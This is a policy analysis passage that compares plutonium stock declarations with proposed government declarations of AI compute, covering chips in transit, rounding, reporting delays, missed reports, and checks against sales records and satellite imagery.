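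Each of the three governments would have a different kind of influence. Norway could cut off the electricity. The United States could give orders to the company, since governments have some authority over their own companies abroad. Japan could regulate the developer and any model it brought home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* warns that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it.

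The location of the compute is the best basis for a first declaration because it avoids double counting and shows where inspectors would have to go. Each government should also list the owners' countries, which the plutonium form does not include. Use by customers is harder to declare because customers change within days and companies would resist revealing them. A yearly average of use by each foreign country's customers might be an acceptable substitute.

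### Chips in transit

Plutonium shipments are rare, so governments could leave the wording of the note on transit unclear for years without affecting the totals much. Chips, however, are shipped constantly. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025. If the world's stock grew at the same rate and chips took a month to travel from factory to data centre, chips in transit would equal about 8 percent of those already installed. For a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that is about 1.6 million.

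Chips are also hardest to follow at this stage. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. The method reveals little while the chip is in a box or a warehouse. Many chips pass through small resellers around the world, which makes their paperwork hard to trace.

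Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of every transfer, as well as approval from the international body. A voluntary arrangement could adopt a simpler rule, under which the exporting country counts chips until the importing country confirms their arrival. Both governments would report these chips on a separate line so that readers could compare the two figures.

### How coarse the figures can be

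How much rounding governments can safely allow depends on what a hidden cluster could do. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed bans on AI training runs that start at anywhere from 10^24 arithmetic operations in the strictest case to 10^27 in the loosest, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest limit, calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach it. The table applies their method to the largest amount of compute that rounding could hide, and extends it to the loosest limit.

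| Figures rounded to the nearest | Most that rounding could hide | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 500 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 231 days |

The calculation assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without interruption, so real training runs would take longer. Even so, rounding to the nearest 10,000 chips would be far too coarse under the strictest limit and harmless under the loosest. Governments would have to agree roughly which training runs worried them before choosing a rounding unit.

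They would also have to revise it often. A bomb will need about as much plutonium next year as it does now, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year, and Barnett gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the lowest of these rates, a hidden cluster could train a model in 2027 that would have required a cluster three times as large in 2026.

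### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Governments typically publish their plutonium figures eight months after the end of the year. The latest figure is therefore eight months old when it appears and 20 months old when the next one replaces it, with an average age of 14 months. This delay matters little for plutonium because stocks change slowly. The declared total grew by about 1.3 percent in 2024.

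The table shows what the same delays would do to a national stock of compute that grew 2.5 times a year.

| Age of the latest figure | True plutonium stock, as a multiple of the figure | True compute stock, as a multiple of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.003 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | 1.01 | 1.8 |
| 14 months | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| 20 months | 1.02 | 4.6 |

By the time a declaration of 1 million H100-equivalents was 14 months old, the country would have 2.9 million if its stock grew as fast as the leading supercomputers did up to 2025. A national stock may grow more slowly, but even if it only doubled each year, the country would have more than 2.2 million.

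The figure would understate the country's capabilities by more than this, because its developers would also be using their chips more efficiently. If the number of operations they needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, the country could do about ten times as much useful training as the old figure implied.

More frequent reports would reduce the error considerably. The United States already requires some foreign data centres approved to receive controlled chips to report twice a year and keep inventory logs, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The 90-day updates in the draft treaty would be better still. Governments could also publish the capacity they expect to add in the coming year, as Japan does for its plutonium. Large data centres take long enough to build that their owners should know much of this in advance.

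### What a missed report should trigger

The plutonium guidelines specify no response when a country misses a report. Analysts could reuse an old American plutonium figure with little error, but a compute figure reused after two missed years could be about one-sixth of the true figure.

Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could respond to unclear signs that someone has broken an agreement by first asking for clarification, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks, and finally seeking a temporary shutdown of some clusters or imposing partial penalties. A state that had only volunteered figures would probably reject everything after the request for clarification.

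Milder responses could still be automatic, so that no government had to decide whether to complain. The office that circulated the figures could publish a list of missing reports the day after the deadline. If a report was still missing after three months, the other participants could publish their own estimate. Staying silent would then benefit the government that had not reported less than before, and it could correct the estimate only by reporting.

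The participants could also promise to give notice before they stopped declaring. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice from a state that wanted to leave. Nobody could force a government to give notice under a voluntary arrangement, but breaking a specific promise would look worse than not sending a form.

If one government stopped reporting, it would be a mistake for the others to suspend their reports in response. They would lose each other's figures as well, and a government that had stopped because it valued secrecy might welcome that.

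### Companies own most of the compute

A government can report its civil plutonium fairly easily because only a few licensed plants handle it, and the law already requires those plants to keep accounts. Most AI compute belongs to companies, which don't have to tell their governments how much they have unless a law requires it. Governments declaring AI compute would commonly face the difficulty Germany had in reporting the plutonium that its electricity companies held abroad.

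The United States could not rely on its export records to supply the missing information. Avellar and Grunewald explain that these records show the total shipped to a customer over time, not what the customer has now. The general record-keeping rules for exporters do not cover inventory logs either.

Domestic reporting therefore has to come first. Scher and Thiergart would require large compute providers to tell their national regulator where their AI data centres are, and would use inspections to check the reports. Barnett also recommends mandatory reports on hardware stocks. A government would benefit from this information even if no other country reciprocated, since it cannot plan electricity supplies or enforce its own AI rules without knowing where the compute is.

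Chips also go out of use in ways that plutonium does not. Owners replace them after some years, resell them or keep them for spares, and a government could lower its declared total by claiming that old chips were scrap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. This rule would prevent such cheating but gradually fill the totals with obsolete hardware, which is another reason to list chips by type.

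The plutonium guidelines' aim of balancing supply and demand has no obvious counterpart for AI compute. Critics can compare Japan's plutonium with the amount its reactors will use and ask what the rest is for. A country with a great deal of compute can always find customers for it, so a large declared total is not evidence of bad intentions.

A small declared figure may not be reassuring either. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Declarations of compute could show which countries can train such models, but not which can use one that someone else has released or that they have stolen.

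### Checking declarations against sales

Compute is clearly easier to track than plutonium in one respect, because a few companies make nearly all the chips and keep records of their sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

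The check would work like the calculation that exposed the missing fuel at Genkai. Suppose a country declares 1 million H100-equivalents at the start of a year. Manufacturers record sales of 900,000 to buyers there, and inspectors certify the destruction of 50,000. The country should have 1.85 million at the end of the year. If it declares 1.6 million, its government must explain what happened to the other 250,000. Buyers may have resold them abroad or left them in a warehouse, or the government may have omitted them from its declaration.

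Public sources already allow a rough version of this. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But it has traced only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. Sales records are therefore a much better check on how much compute a country's companies own than on how much is located in the country.

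The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and others held by smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of them, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, unlike plutonium, give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China would have a strong reason to leave these chips out of its declaration, because declaring them would mean admitting that buyers there had evaded American export controls.

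Inspectors also cannot always trust what they see. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent the real servers to China, then showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial number stickers.

Sales records also work best for countries that import their chips, because those countries do not control the seller's accounts. The records are less independent for the United States, where Nvidia is based, although TSMC's production records could help. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, and foreign governments cannot audit them. As with plutonium, outsiders would therefore find it easiest to check the countries that worried them least. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that governments may be able to make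 their companies falsify records.

Satellites would provide some independent evidence about the others. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, but missed the four below that size. This was a single small test, and none of the owners was trying to hide their data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Governments could still be fairly sure of noticing the largest data centres, whereas satellite images cannot show how much plutonium is inside a store.

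### Whether to start without verification

The best argument for unverified declarations is that governments could start making them soon. They would have to count their own compute, agree on common definitions and find out which figures their companies could not supply. Any later inspectors would need the results. Barnett adds that exchanging information could prepare the United States and China diplomatically for verification, and help each judge how close the other was to dangerous AI systems.

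Publishing an official figure also lets outsiders show when it is wrong, as Takubo did over the fuel at Genkai. Analysts with sales records could do the same for declarations of compute.

Declarations may never lead to verification. In almost three decades, the nine governments have not added it to the plutonium guidelines. States that disliked inspections could point to their declarations as proof that they were already open. If anyone hopes to add verification to compute declarations later, the original agreement should set a date for negotiating it.

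Some researchers doubt that unverified figures would reassure anyone. Scher and colleagues expect that if owners submitted chips for monitoring voluntarily, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting by developers does not remove the need for outside checks. These objections matter most if a government would have to make concessions based on a rival's figures, and less if the figures are only one source among several.

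Declarations could also do harm. A government that learned from official figures that it was behind might build data centres faster. If governments expected a later treaty to set limits in proportion to existing stocks, they might exaggerate their compute or buy more in advance. Plutonium declarations created less temptation of this kind, because few governments wanted their stocks to look large.

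The most serious danger is that a government would stop reporting just when its figures became important. China stopped at such a point, and a government about to overtake its rivals in compute might do the same. Its rivals would also have less time to respond than they would with plutonium. China's pilot plant needed years to separate a tonne of plutonium, while a stock of compute that grew 2.5-fold each year would be more than six times as large after two years.

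On balance, unverified declarations are worth starting if governments use them to build accounts and ask each other better questions. No government should limit its own AI development because a rival's unverified figure looks low. The arrangement would be safest if its members collected sales records and satellite images from the beginning, so that they could still reasonably estimate a member's compute after it stopped reporting.
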